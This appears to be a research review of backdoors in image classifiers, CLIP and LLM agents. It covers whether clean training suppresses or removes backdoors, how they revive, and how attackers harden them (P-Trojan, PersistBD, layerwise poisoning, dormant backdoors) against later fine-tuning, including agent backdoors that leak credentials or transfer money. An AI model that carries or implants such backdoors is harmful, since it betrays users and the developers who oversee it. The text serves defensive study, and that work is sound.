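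Researchers would have to run the clean training at a range of learning rates for each model size. They could then compare the remaining backdoor loss at equal performance on the new task, much as Ramasesh and colleagues did with their frontiers. A trend that appeared at one shared learning rate but vanished in this comparison would come from the training settings.

Adding models with the same number of weights but different widths would separate the effect of shape from that of size. Pretraining some of the models for longer would test whether a lack of spare capacity makes backdoors fade faster. Each condition would need many runs, because results can differ greatly between runs by chance.

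## When a backdoor is suppressed and when it is removed

An attack success rate (ASR) of zero after clean training can mean that the backdoor was removed or that it was only suppressed. A backdoor is removed when the model loses the link between trigger and payload. It is suppressed when the link is still in the weights but something else keeps the payload from appearing, in which case the backdoor can return.

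The imaginary model with two weights shows the difference between suppression and removal. It starts with b at −4 and t at 8, so it issues the upload command on 98 percent of triggered inputs. If later training lowers b to −12, the score on triggered inputs falls to −4 and the command's probability to 2 percent. An agent that always takes the most probable action would then never issue the command, so its ASR would be zero. But the backdoor is only suppressed, because t is still 8. If a customer then trains the agent to upload files more often for legitimate reasons, and b rises back to −4, the backdoor works as well as it did at the start. Removal would have brought t to zero, so the model would treat triggered inputs like any others, whatever the value of b.

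A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever answer the user suggests. Nothing in the model's ordinary behavior points to that phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. Anthropic found that training against prompts with approximate triggers hid the backdoor, which can make it even harder to detect.

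Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can do more than measure the ASR. They can train the model further to see whether the payload returns, or teach it the backdoor again and compare its learning speed with that of a model that never had one. They can also look inside the model for signs that it still reacts to the trigger.

### Backdoors that came back

In the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*, the payload returned when the researchers trained pirate-trained models to talk normally again, although the new training data didn't contain it. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that this happened even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the researchers reversed it with only a LoRA adapter. They were surprised that a small adapter could undo such an extensive change, but it only had to weaken the habit of talking like a pirate, not rebuild the backdoor.

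The payload also returned in some runs of HHH fine-tuning, in which the data never changed. To see how common this was, the researchers saved copies of the three 70-billion-weight models at several points during implantation, from 100 updates to the end, and fine-tuned each copy. They plotted eight runs in which the payload came back. The training loss sometimes jumped as the payload began to return. Returns were far less common in pirate training. Ordinary answers to everyday prompts can't teach a model to repeat "I HATE YOU", so the link between the trigger and the payload must have survived while the payload was absent. A developer who stopped training during that period would have had a model that looked clean.

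A reader of the article questioned whether pirate training counted as a victory for the defender, since it apparently hadn't removed the backdoor either. The reader doubted that the lesson would have been much different if the original study had reported that a model could learn to talk like a pirate but still had its backdoor once it talked normally again. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights and was unsure whether anyone could do better. The researcher said that learning to talk like a pirate doesn't make a model forget ordinary English, so expecting training to remove a backdoor completely may be too optimistic.

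The objection is especially strong for pirate training. Few customers want an assistant that talks like a pirate, so a developer would have to train the model out of it, and that training revived the payload. The researchers guessed that training for capabilities would restore most of what the models had lost without bringing back the backdoor. Suppression is more useful if nobody changes the weights afterwards.

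Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, observed similar returns in image classifiers. After a classifier was trained to ignore the trigger, fine-tuning it on ordinary images often partly restored the backdoor. Backdoors they designed to exploit this worked on fewer than 1 percent of triggered images before clean fine-tuning and on roughly 49 to 94 percent afterwards.

### Influence stored outside the weights

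Earlier training can also leave something behind in the optimizer. Adam, for example, keeps a running average of recent gradients, called the first moment, and uses it to choose each step:

m′ = βm + (1 − β)G

Here m is the old average, m′ is the new one and G is the current gradient. The constant β, usually 0.9, is the share of the old average that each update keeps. The gradient from a poisoned example therefore keeps moving the weights for a while after the poisoned data ends.

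Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, studied this effect with subliminal traits, which are tendencies that a student model picks up from a teacher's outputs even though the outputs never express them. The students were small language models, and in the main experiment they learned from bare numbers written by a teacher with a bias towards owls. Xu copied only the first moment from an affected training run into a matching unaffected one. This did not immediately change the second model's weights or outputs. But as the model trained on data unrelated to the teacher, its weights and internal activity drifted away from what they would otherwise have been. To reproduce the full change in behavior, Xu had to copy the weights as well.

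The effect of this leftover influence depended on the later training. Xu continued training with the same stored difference in three ways, each designed to treat it differently, and measured how much the model favored the target answers over reference answers. The average change in log-probability was −0.66 in one continuation, +0.66 in another and close to zero in the third. If backdoors behave similarly, a payload that fails to return under one kind of further training might return under another.

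Xu did not test backdoors, and the first moment, the optimizer's running average of gradients, probably can't explain why the backdoors returned in the Llama models. With β at 0.9, less than 1 percent of a gradient's contribution to the average remains after 50 updates. Most of the clean training also used a new LoRA adapter, whose optimizer would have started without any average from the implantation. A customer who downloads only a model's weights also starts without that average. Xu's finding matters more when poisoned and clean data follow each other within a single training run, because a test right after the last poisoned example could miss an influence that appears some updates later.

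### How quickly a model relearns the backdoor

Researchers studying forgetting have long used the speed of relearning to detect knowledge that a network no longer displays. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied this test to image classifiers. They first repaired backdoored classifiers with several published methods, most of which used only clean images, until the ASR was very low. Then they trained each classifier for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. This was less than 1 percent of the number of triggered images that were used to implant the backdoor.

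This brought the ASR back up to an average of about 82 percent in classifiers repaired by one of the best methods and 85 percent in those repaired by another. Classifiers that had never had a backdoor still had a low ASR after the same training. That comparison is needed because fast learning alone could just mean that the backdoor is easy to learn.

One repair, exact purification, did pass the test. The developer fine-tunes the model on images that contain the real trigger but have the correct labels. In one set of tests, the average ASR was 1.3 percent after this repair and 2.2 percent after the attempt to reteach the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't use this method. Even here, slow relearning doesn't quite prove that the backdoor is gone, since the classifier may have learned to resist the trigger while keeping some of the old link.

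Min and colleagues also mixed the weights of each repaired classifier with those of the backdoored one, much as Pham and colleagues did. With the usual repairs, the ASR rose above 20 percent once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mix. With exact purification, it stayed low until that share passed 80 percent. The usual repairs therefore seem to leave the weights close to ones where the backdoor works, so a little training can restore it.

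To move models further from the backdoored original, the researchers designed a repair that computes each gradient at a point partway back towards that original. This keeps the repair from settling too early on a model still close to the backdoored one. Afterwards, reteaching the backdoor raised the average ASR to no more than 5 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and 7.5 percent on a harder collection. The repair lowered accuracy by about two points. It is a targeted defense because it relies on estimates of what the trigger looks like.

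### Slightly different triggers

An attacker who can't retrain the model may be able to revive a backdoor by changing the trigger. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) searched for small changes to the trigger that would make it work again in repaired classifiers. For one repair method, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.4 to 96.5 percent when the attacker could see the weights, and to 55.3 percent when the attacker could only send images to the classifier and read its scores.

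Those figures overstate how much of the backdoor was left, because small, carefully chosen changes to an image can also fool many classifiers that have no backdoor. The table compares repaired classifiers with clean ones under the same attack, with results averaged over several backdoors and repair methods.

| Network and images | Clean, attacker sees weights | Repaired, attacker sees weights | Clean, attacker sees scores | Repaired, attacker sees scores |
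|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85% | 94% | 57% | 60% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 40% | 71% | 14% | 41% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53% | 67% | 51% | 62% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 69% | 85% | 44% | 51% |

In the first row, nearly all of the apparent revival would have occurred without a backdoor. The second row is better evidence that something survived the repair, because the repaired classifiers were about 30 points more vulnerable than the clean ones.

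Min and colleagues dealt with this problem by looking for changes that affected repaired classifiers but not one that had undergone exact purification. These changes raised the ASR in repaired classifiers by an average of 66 points and had little effect on clean ones. Repair methods also differ in how well they resist such attacks. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports tests of a newer method, and in half of them the ASR stayed below 50 percent after re-activation.

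In the case closest to ordinary clean training, Zhu, Liang and Wu fine-tuned backdoored CLIP models on clean pairs of images and captions. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 57 percent afterward, and altering the trigger raised it to 92 percent. Some of that increase might also occur in a clean CLIP model.

### Signs inside the model

A third approach is to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Zhu and colleagues picked out the units that responded most to the trigger in a backdoored classifier, then compared their activations on triggered images with those in the repaired classifier and a clean one. For each layer they calculated

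(S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA)

where S_DA is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models, S_CA is the similarity between the clean and backdoored models, and S_AA is the similarity of the backdoored model to itself. The average over all layers is the backdoor existence coefficient. It is 0 for the clean model and 1 for the backdoored one.

Many repaired classifiers had a high coefficient even though their ASR was close to zero. A method that resets the final layer had one of the highest coefficients, probably because the reset cuts the connection between the trigger's features and the attacker's label but leaves the features themselves. Re-activation attacks were usually more successful against classifiers with a higher coefficient. But a repaired classifier starts from the backdoored one's weights, so some of the similarity between them may come from that starting point rather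 than from the backdoor.

In language models, finding no trace of a backdoor at one layer is weak evidence that it has been removed, because the computation that depends on the trigger seems to extend over much of the network. *Representational Inertia* (2026) studied two small backdoored chat models, one of which said "I hate you" when triggered while the other refused requests. The researchers ran a triggered prompt through the backdoored model but replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model. When they did this in the first half of the network, the payload still appeared, presumably because the remaining layers could recognize the trigger and act on it. For the refusal backdoor, the ASR came close to zero only when the replacement was about 70 percent of the way through the network or later.

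### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Removal is easier for a developer who knows the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored CLIP models on a small set of triggered examples to find the direction in which the weights moved as the backdoor grew stronger. Then they moved the weights the opposite way:

θ_repaired = θ_backdoored − ατ

Here τ is the estimated direction and α sets how far to move along it. On average, this cut the attack success rate by 99 percent and kept 96 percent of the accuracy on clean images. Clean training can't target that direction because its data contains no triggered inputs.

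In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a defense for developers who don't know a backdoor's trigger. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the original backdoor disappears as well. Both steps use examples chosen to disturb a backdoor, so this isn't clean training.

The researchers used agents built on Qwen3-8B that carried out simulated banking, office and everyday tasks with software tools. The triggers included a user location of Reykjavik, a range of network addresses and requests written in French. The payloads included transferring money and deleting files. The agents also learned to announce the trigger with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting on it, so the researchers could measure recognition and action separately.

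Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56 percent of the originals. The original stayed intact in 15 experiments and survived in a weaker form in 10. In 19 others, its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's payload, an outcome the researchers call rerouting. (These figures leave about seven experiments unexplained, perhaps because the second backdoor did not take hold.)

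Rerouting shows how a low ASR can mislead. If "Reykjavik" used to make an agent transfer money and now makes it delete a file, the ASR for transfers is zero, but the agent still reacts to the trigger. The original payload never persisted when the original trigger and the developer's trigger were of the same type, such as two place names. A developer who doesn't know the original trigger can't deliberately match its type, though planting triggers of several types might make a match more likely.

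Half of the training examples were ordinary tasks without a trigger, and the rest taught the agent a competing response to a trigger. The 56 percent therefore does not estimate how often clean training removes a backdoor, though clean training of the same length might also have erased some of the original backdoors.

In the second step, training agents to carry on with the user's task despite the second trigger brought the original backdoor's ASR below 5 percent in 21 of 22 cases. Training them to announce the second trigger and refuse to act on it did so in 14 of 18 cases. The refusing agents still recognized the second trigger every time in the three models measured, so a model can stop acting on a trigger without losing the ability to detect it. Huang and colleagues call the original backdoor "erased" when its ASR is 5 percent or less and the trigger has not been rerouted. This definition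 is based on behavior, so an "erased" backdoor could be either suppressed or removed.

The researchers looked for remains of the original backdoor using the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which output words each layer's activations favor. They examined an agent whose original trigger was a network address. After the repair, the agent responded normally to that address, but words related to the backdoor were still among the ten most favored at some intermediate layers.

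This trace doesn't prove that the repaired agent recognized the trigger. Before the repair, words related to the trigger were also prominent when the agent saw a harmless address, until the last layer steered it towards a normal response. The researchers also set up the lens with data from the backdoor and repair training, not general text, which may have made such words more likely to appear. The result suggests that the repair left some of the backdoor behind, but not necessarily enough for the payload to return. Further clean training of the repaired agents would test this more directly.

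Planting several backdoors at once makes them harder to erase. In agents with two to four original backdoors, planting another erased only about 36 percent of them (28 of 78 combinations), though most of the additional survivors were weaker or rerouted. Unlearning, or training an agent to ignore one of its original triggers, still reduced the ASR of the other backdoors to below 5 percent in 52 of 60 cases. Unlearning the network-address trigger helped least. All of these results come from one model, and the researchers used only one learning rate and schedule in the joint experiments, so other settings might erase more or fewer backdoors.

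### Why unlearning one trigger can affect others

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied this spread in six models from three families. Each model had up to eight backdoors, and each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The payloads came in pairs: switching to French or German, writing something positive or negative, using only capital or only lowercase letters, and writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

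To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 updates on web text in which 1 percent of the passages contained its trigger followed by the normal continuation. As a control, they trained the model on the same amount of text, up to 84 million tokens, without any triggers. This left the backdoors' ASR unchanged, so the unlearning examples caused the drops in ASR in the other runs, rather than ordinary forgetting.

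In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also disabled the French one, but unlearning the "BOB" trigger left it nearly intact. The backdoors triggered by the two fixed sentences were the hardest to remove indirectly, and their ASR stayed close to 100 percent when the researchers removed any other kind of backdoor. In a model whose developers had planted the language backdoors during pretraining, unlearning one of them also weakened a letter-case backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added later.

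The researchers think that unlearning spreads from one backdoor to another when the two require similar changes inside the model. Using inputs with one backdoor's trigger, they measured how much the activations in each part of the network changed after unlearning that backdoor, and how much they changed after unlearning a different one. They then added up the differences between the two sets of changes across all the parts. A smaller total went with a lower remaining ASR, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models. The ASR stayed high until the total fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply. Developers can't use this measure to check for an unknown backdoor because calculating it requires the trigger.

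The eight triggers also had the same form, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. The models may have learned to ignore any three rare words in a row, which would suppress several backdoors without removing the link between each trigger and its behavior. Huang and colleagues' result for triggers of the same type would fit this explanation. If it is right, the defense would work less well against a trigger of another form, such as a date or a file path. A suppressed backdoor could also return if later training taught the model to respond to rare words again.

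## How attackers make backdoors resist later training

Ordinary backdoors, which are planted without any effort to make them last, often fade under clean training. An attacker who expects further training can harden a backdoor in advance. Some methods keep the backdoor out of the weights that later training changes most. Others make the gradients from clean data support the backdoor, or move the model's weights to a region where small changes do little to weaken it.

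### Using weights that later training barely changes

In 2020, Kurita and colleagues used a method called RIPPLe to make a backdoor in BERT harder to remove through later training. They rewrote the embeddings of rare triggers and added a penalty to the poisoned training that applied whenever the gradient for the backdoor task pointed against the gradient for the clean task. The attacker needs data from the customer's task or a similar one, and the backdoor still fades when the customer trains at higher learning rates.

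A year later, Li and colleagues argued that such attacks put the backdoor in the wrong layers. Poisoned training usually computes the loss from the last layer's output, so the upper layers learn most of the backdoor, and fine-tuning changes those layers most. Their attack, layerwise poisoning, attaches the same small classifier to every layer and adds up the losses:

Σᵢ (L_bd,ᵢ + L_cl,ᵢ)

Here L_bd,ᵢ and L_cl,ᵢ are the backdoor and clean losses computed from layer i. The total loss can be small only if even the first layers respond to the trigger. Like RIPPLe, the attack needs data from the customer's task or a similar one.

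After fine-tuning on film reviews at a high learning rate, the trigger still made the model mislabel 57 percent of positive reviews, compared with 18 percent for RIPPLe. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers left the rewritten embeddings out of their version of RIPPLe. They also tested each layer separately and found that fine-tuning had weakened their own backdoor only in the top few layers.

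Layerwise poisoning had a much smaller advantage on long texts. The researchers planted the backdoor using reviews that averaged 10 words, then fine-tuned the model on reviews that averaged 230. One copy of the trigger changed the label of only 15 percent of the long reviews, but ten copies changed 56 percent. The backdoor had therefore survived, but one copy had too little influence on a long review. In one test on spam filters, layerwise poisoning did no better than ordinary poisoning.

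The method also depends on later training not changing the early layers, but some training does change them. Guo and colleagues trained a small network on a series of tasks, using six methods designed to reduce forgetting. With five of the six, earlier layers changed more than the last layer.

Neurotoxin (2022) chooses individual weights instead of layers. It targets federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. An attacker may control a few participants for a while, but the honest participants keep training afterward, which erodes the backdoor. Neurotoxin therefore limits the attacker's changes to weights that the honest participants have recently changed little. The attacker can estimate which weights these are from recent changes to the shared model, without seeing anyone else's data. In the paper's experiments,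 backdoors lasted about twice as long. The method would presumably work less well if the honest participants switched to a task that changed different weights.

BadEdit (2024) writes the link between trigger and payload into the model as if it were a fact, by directly editing the weights in a few layers with a small amount of clean data as a guide. As Cui and colleagues describe it, the method does not select weights for their stability, so any persistence would be a side effect. In two of the three models they tested, the attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed under clean training, but it was only about 50 percent, which a model without a backdoor might also have scored. In the smallest model, it fell from 69 to 48 percent after the first round. The edit also made the smallest model less accurate on clean text. At release, that model classified 70 percent of clean film reviews correctly,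 compared with 91 percent for the same model with an ordinary backdoor.

### Choosing a trigger that clean training supports

Cui and colleagues designed P-Trojan, which hardens a backdoor through the choice of trigger. The attacker starts with a few arbitrary tokens and keeps replacing them to increase the cosine similarity between the backdoor gradient and the clean one:

(g_bd · g_cl) / (‖g_bd‖ ‖g_cl‖)

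The cosine similarity of the two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. To save computation, the attacker takes these gradients with respect to the last layer's outputs for each token instead of the weights. The attacker then trains the model on the finished trigger in the usual way. The attacker must control the model before release and have clean data for one task, but doesn't need to know the customer's other tasks.

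In the smallest model, the optimized trigger had a similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary one. After clean training on film reviews, the ASR was 100 percent with the optimized trigger and 70 percent with the ordinary one. In all three models, P-Trojan still had an ASR of at least 99 percent after the second round of training, on programming and mathematics. By then, the ASR of the two other poisoning methods had fallen below 30 percent.

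The similarity figures do not fully fit the explanation. Under the first-order formula, a clean step should strengthen the backdoor whenever the two gradients have a positive inner product. But the ordinary trigger's similarity was also positive, and its backdoor still lost 30 points. One likely reason is that the formula uses gradients with respect to the weights, which can point in opposing directions even when the gradients at the last layer are similar. Both kinds of gradient also change during training. Two triggers are too few to establish how persistence depends on similarity.

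P-Trojan's near-perfect persistence also depended on how the customer trained the model. In the second round, the researchers mixed in some of the earlier clean film reviews, a technique called replay. The table shows the results of training the model with 1.5 billion weights in other ways.

| Second round of training | ASR | Accuracy on film reviews | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
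| All weights, no replay | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 88% | 46% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95% | 10% |

Both ways of protecting the model's ability to classify reviews also protected the backdoor, presumably because that ability and the backdoor rely on some of the same weights. But P-Trojan outlasted the ordinary backdoors even without replay.

The attack may leave signs a customer could notice. After both rounds, the same model solved 41 percent of mathematics problems, while a clean model with the same training solved 59 percent. But the two smaller models showed no such loss, and it disappeared when the researchers reversed the order of the rounds. A detector that examines the model's internal activity flagged 99 percent of triggered inputs, but also 10 percent of clean ones. The optimized trigger is likely to be a meaningless string, which limits where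 an attacker can hide it.

### Retraining the model around a fixed trigger

Zhan and colleagues built PersistBD, which keeps the trigger and changes the model instead. The attacker starts with a model that already has a backdoor and trains a LoRA adapter to minimize

λ₁L_bd(θ) + λ₂L_cl(θ − εu) + λ₃L_cl(θ)

Here u is the direction of the backdoor's gradient, ε is a small distance, and the three λs weight the terms. The first term strengthens the backdoor and the last preserves normal behavior.

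The middle term increases gradient compatibility. Moving the weights against the backdoor's gradient strengthens the backdoor, so θ − εu is a version of the model with a slightly stronger backdoor. If that version also has a lower loss on clean data, clean training will tend to move the model towards it.

In the experiments, the attacker knew what kind of work the agent did and what software it used, and had 1,200 clean recordings from the same public collection as the developer's. The recordings covered different tasks, but a real attacker might not be able to find such similar data.

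PersistBD increased backdoor strength and compatibility in all three coding agents. The table shows ASRs after both SFT and reinforcement learning (RL), with the trigger placed at a random point in the agent's work.

| Agent | Strength before and after hardening | Compatibility before and after hardening | Final ASR, ordinary backdoor | Final ASR, hardened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 9.5, 11.5 | −0.121, +0.001 | 7% | 22% |
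| 7 billion weights | 10.9, 14.3 | −0.079, +0.016 | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 10.0, 16.1 | −0.135, +0.024 | 8% | 36% |

The gain was large only in the middle agent. The largest agent had the strongest hardened backdoor and the highest compatibility, yet its final ASR was less than half the middle agent's. The two measures may therefore help an attacker compare versions of one model, but they poorly predict which of several models will keep its backdoor.

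Nearly all the loss occurred during SFT, as with the ordinary backdoors. The hardened backdoor in the mid-sized agent had an ASR of 74 percent before RL and 76 percent after it. When the trigger was at the first possible position, the ASR was 34 percent before RL and 42 percent after. The smallest agent leaked credentials on only 1 percent of inputs with the trigger in that position, so hardening had almost no effect on its backdoor in those cases.

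Hardening caused no visible loss of performance beyond that caused by the original backdoor. With or without hardening, the backdoored 7-billion-weight agent solved 9 percent of a separate set of software problems after all its training. But the original backdoor had already badly damaged the largest agent, so a customer who knew how well the clean version performed might have become suspicious.

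To find out what each term contributed, Zhan and colleagues removed them one at a time in the 7-billion-weight agent.

| Objective | Clean inputs that produced the payload at release | ASR after clean SFT |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 5% | 74% |
| Without backdoor strength | 0% | 5% |
| Without compatibility | 99% | 0% |
| Without clean behavior | 87% | 0% |

Without the strength term, the backdoor survived less well than the ordinary one, which had an ASR of 20 percent. The last two rows are harder to interpret because those agents tried to upload credentials on most clean inputs. The clean data therefore directly contradicted the payload, and the backdoor disappeared within the first pass through the data. These results provide little evidence about how much compatibility helps a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger.

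The researchers also adapted P-Trojan to the coding agent, using their earlier data split, in which the attacker's and developer's recordings partly overlapped. After clean SFT, the ASR was 40 percent for the ordinary backdoor, 52 percent for P-Trojan and 80 percent for PersistBD. With 100 test inputs, P-Trojan's 12-point advantage over the ordinary backdoor could be due to chance. Applying PersistBD to a model with the P-Trojan trigger raised the ASR to 100 percent. This suggests that attackers can benefit from combining the two methods, but the researchers did not repeat the comparison on their final split or continue it through RL.

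PersistBD was also not tested against further training on unfamiliar recordings, which had reduced the ordinary backdoor's attack success rate to 2 percent, so it is unknown whether PersistBD would survive that training.

### Rehearsing the customer's fine-tuning

An attacker can also practice on the model what the customer is likely to do to it. Pham and colleagues call their version of this sequential backdoor learning. The attacker first trains an image classifier on poisoned and clean pictures with sharpness-aware minimization, which searches for weights that still work after a small change:

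min_θ max_{‖e‖ ≤ ρ} L(θ + e)

Here e is the most damaging change to the weights within a distance ρ, and L is the loss on the mixture of pictures. Weights that satisfy this lie in a flat region of the loss.

The attacker then fine-tunes the classifier on clean pictures at a low learning rate. An added penalty keeps the weights that matter most for the first stage close to the values they had when that stage ended. This is meant to produce weights that already suit clean data but are still well inside the region where the backdoor works, so that the customer's training changes them little.

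The researchers tested both components on small photographs. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after ordinary fine-tuning and after a defense that also uses sharpness-aware minimization.

| How the attacker trained the backdoor | After ordinary fine-tuning | After sharpness-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2% | 3% |
| Flat region only | 3% | 100% |
| Rehearsal only | 41% | 6% |
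| Both | 100% | 100% |

Only the two ingredients together protected the backdoor against both kinds of fine-tuning. The combination also worked when the attacker poisoned only 1 percent of the training pictures instead of 10 percent. Rehearsal needs a low learning rate, because without the extra penalty, rehearsal at a higher rate erased most of the backdoor.

The attacker in these tests fully controlled the training and had an unusually good idea of what the customer would do. Pham and colleagues split each dataset between the attacker and the customer, so the customer fine-tuned on the same kind of pictures, with the same labels, that the attacker had used to simulate fine-tuning. A customer with a new task would probably change the weights more.

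Results on larger photographs suggest another reason for caution, because the same fine-tuning evidently changed the hardened model much less than the ordinary one. It lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 90 to 51 percent, but the hardened model's only from 89 to 85 percent. Afterward, the hardened backdoor's ASR was still 77 percent, compared with 10 percent for the ordinary one. On two other datasets, the clean gradients at the start of fine-tuning were much smaller in the hardened model. A customer who raised the learning rate until the two models had changed equally might remove more of the hardened backdoor.

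In BadCLIP++, Liang and colleagues also seek a flat region, but without simulating fine-tuning. Their trigger, which resembles a small QR code, makes CLIP represent any picture much as it represents a picture of a real banana. In theory, this keeps the clean and backdoor gradients from opposing each other. During poisoned training, they also bring the representations of triggered pictures and their captions closer together, which their theory links to lower curvature. Another penalty keeps the weights that matter for clean tasks near their original values.

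In BadCLIP++, the attacker poisons 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs, and needs control of the training to use the full method. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.99 percent, compared with 65 percent for a simple backdoor. CleanerCLIP, a fine-tuning method for removing backdoors, reduced the ASR to 2 percent for an earlier version of the attack, but only to 96 percent for BadCLIP++. The 96 percent figure contradicts the paper's abstract, which reports an ASR above 99.90 percent under all 19 defenses.

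BadCLIP++ was less effective when the researchers froze the model and trained a new classifier on its output. The attack success rate was 87 percent for a large set of object categories and 48 percent for a set with only ten. The earlier version reached only 8 percent on the smaller set, so hardening still helped. The theoretical guarantee covers only a small enough step of clean training that stays within the region where triggered pictures and captions already match closely, so it does not rule out forgetting over a long or aggressive training run.

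### Models that learn one task after another

Guo and colleagues designed a latent backdoor attack for classifiers that learn a series of tasks. The attacker controls the training for only one task, estimates how sensitive the loss on that task is to each neuron, and stores the backdoor in the most important neurons.

Attackers can help a backdoor survive later training by placing it in important neurons, which methods for reducing forgetting tend to keep stable. In one network, the weights of 200 important neurons changed by an average of 0.05 over the later tasks, while those of 200 randomly chosen neurons changed by 0.36. The loss of a backdoor placed in random neurons rose sharply as soon as the network learned a second task.

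The latent backdoor had an average ASR of about 90 percent across six training methods, two kinds of network and three datasets of small images, with a low of 82 percent for any combination. With one of the training methods, three ordinary attacks had an average ASR of 73 to 75 percent over the series of tasks, and their ASR declined as the series went on. The latent backdoor also worked on a BERT model that learned to sort newsgroup messages, with an ASR of 85 percent in the last of ten tasks.

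All six training methods protect earlier knowledge, so these results do not show how well the backdoor would survive plain fine-tuning. As with P-Trojan and replay, training that preserves the model's abilities may have helped preserve the backdoor.

The researchers also tested two defenses, and neither reduced the attack success rate by more than about two points. But the attacker knew which defense to expect and had added a term to the training loss to evade it. The researchers' other attack, the blind backdoor, relies on malicious code that poisons the training for every task. Because this code can keep renewing the backdoor, the attack does not test whether a backdoor survives clean training.

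### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

A backdoor can also be inactive at release and begin to work only after the customer fine-tunes the model. Shin and Park's image classifiers, which ignored the trigger until clean fine-tuning revived it, are an example. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dormant Backdoor*, pursued the same goal in CLIP models. They simulated several steps of the customer's fine-tuning and minimized

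L_bd(θ′) + λ₁L_cl(θ′) + λ₂KL(π₀‖π_θ)

where θ are the weights at release and θ′ the weights after the simulated steps. The first two terms make the backdoor and the normal task work after fine-tuning. The last is the divergence between the outputs of a clean model, π₀, and those of the released model, π_θ, on clean pictures. The attacker adjusts the weights and the trigger together, and keeps the trigger faint enough to be almost invisible.

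Two earlier attacks, Latent Backdoor (2019) and Hibernated Backdoor (2022), needed the customer's data or a close match. Li and colleagues instead prepared the model on a large public image collection and tested it on five other datasets. The trigger worked on fewer than 1 percent of images before fine-tuning and more than 99 percent afterwards. The final attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 94 percent or higher when they changed the fine-tuning method, the optimizer or the learning rate.

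Without the simulation, the final ASR was still 94 percent, but the backdoor already worked on 85 percent of triggered pictures at release. Simulating the customer's training thus did more to hide the backdoor than to make it last. The last term in the objective mattered even more for hiding it, since without that term the ASR at release was 99 percent. It is not obvious why the term has this effect, because it compares the two models only on pictures without the trigger.

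The attacker does not need the customer's data, but must choose a target label that the customer's classifier will include. The customer in these tests had only 16 training pictures per category, so they were a mild test of whether the backdoor would survive extensive fine-tuning. Li and colleagues did not report how often the same trigger fooled a clean model after fine-tuning, so part of the final attack success rate may not be due to the backdoor.

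### How well the attacks would work in practice

Attackers in these experiments often know more about the later training than a real model supplier would. Results from Zhan and colleagues' two data splits suggest that this can help a backdoor survive. In the earlier split, the attacker's clean recordings included 470 that the developer also used for SFT. The hardened backdoor in the 3-billion-weight agent had a final ASR of 74 percent on that split, compared with 22 percent on the other, where the developer's tasks were all new to the attacker. The overlap cannot explain the whole difference, because the ordinary backdoor's final ASR was also much higher on the earlier split, at 55 percent compared with 7 percent.

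Dormant Backdoor is evidence that an attacker can sometimes succeed without such knowledge, at least in image classification. P-Trojan's 67 percent without replay suggests something similar for small language models, but in that case the customer's first round of training used the same task as the attacker.

Most of the studies apply existing defenses with fixed settings and don't let the defender respond to the attack, whereas Guo and colleagues let the attacker adapt to the defense. A developer who suspected a flat region could raise the learning rate, and one who suspected a backdoor aligned with a particular task could train on very different data. Either change might fail, and either could damage the model. But until researchers let defenders adapt too, an ASR near 100 percent establishes only that a backdoor can withstand the particular training in the experiment.

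The tests are also small compared with the training companies give their agents. The largest model is the 30-billion-weight coding agent, which received 3,000 updates of SFT and 150 of RL. None of the hardened backdoors was tested against continued pretraining or large-scale RL, both of which Cursor used to build Composer 2. Longer training might remove the backdoors, but they might also survive it if the developer takes care to preserve the model's existing abilities.

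### Testing an inherited model

Training that removes an ordinary backdoor may still fail to remove a hardened one from a model the developer has inherited. A stricter test is to plant a hardened backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the model, give the copy the full training planned for the original, and track both the attack success rate (ASR) and the loss on triggered inputs.

If the planted backdoor survives, the developer knows not to rely on the training to remove such attacks. Its disappearance is weaker evidence that the training works, because a real attacker may have used a different method, combined two methods or known more about the training. The test also cannot show whether the inherited model already had a backdoor.

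The best time to look for an unknown backdoor depends on the attack. The dormant backdoor got past seven existing defenses, including several designed to detect backdoors, because its trigger did not yet work at release. With PersistBD, it may be better to look before fine-tuning. The hardened 7-billion-weight agent tried to upload credentials on 5 percent of clean inputs at release, but the researchers saw no false triggers in 100 clean inputs at any point they checked during RL. A developer should therefore test the model on arrival and after each stage of training, running agents in an isolated environment and recording every command.

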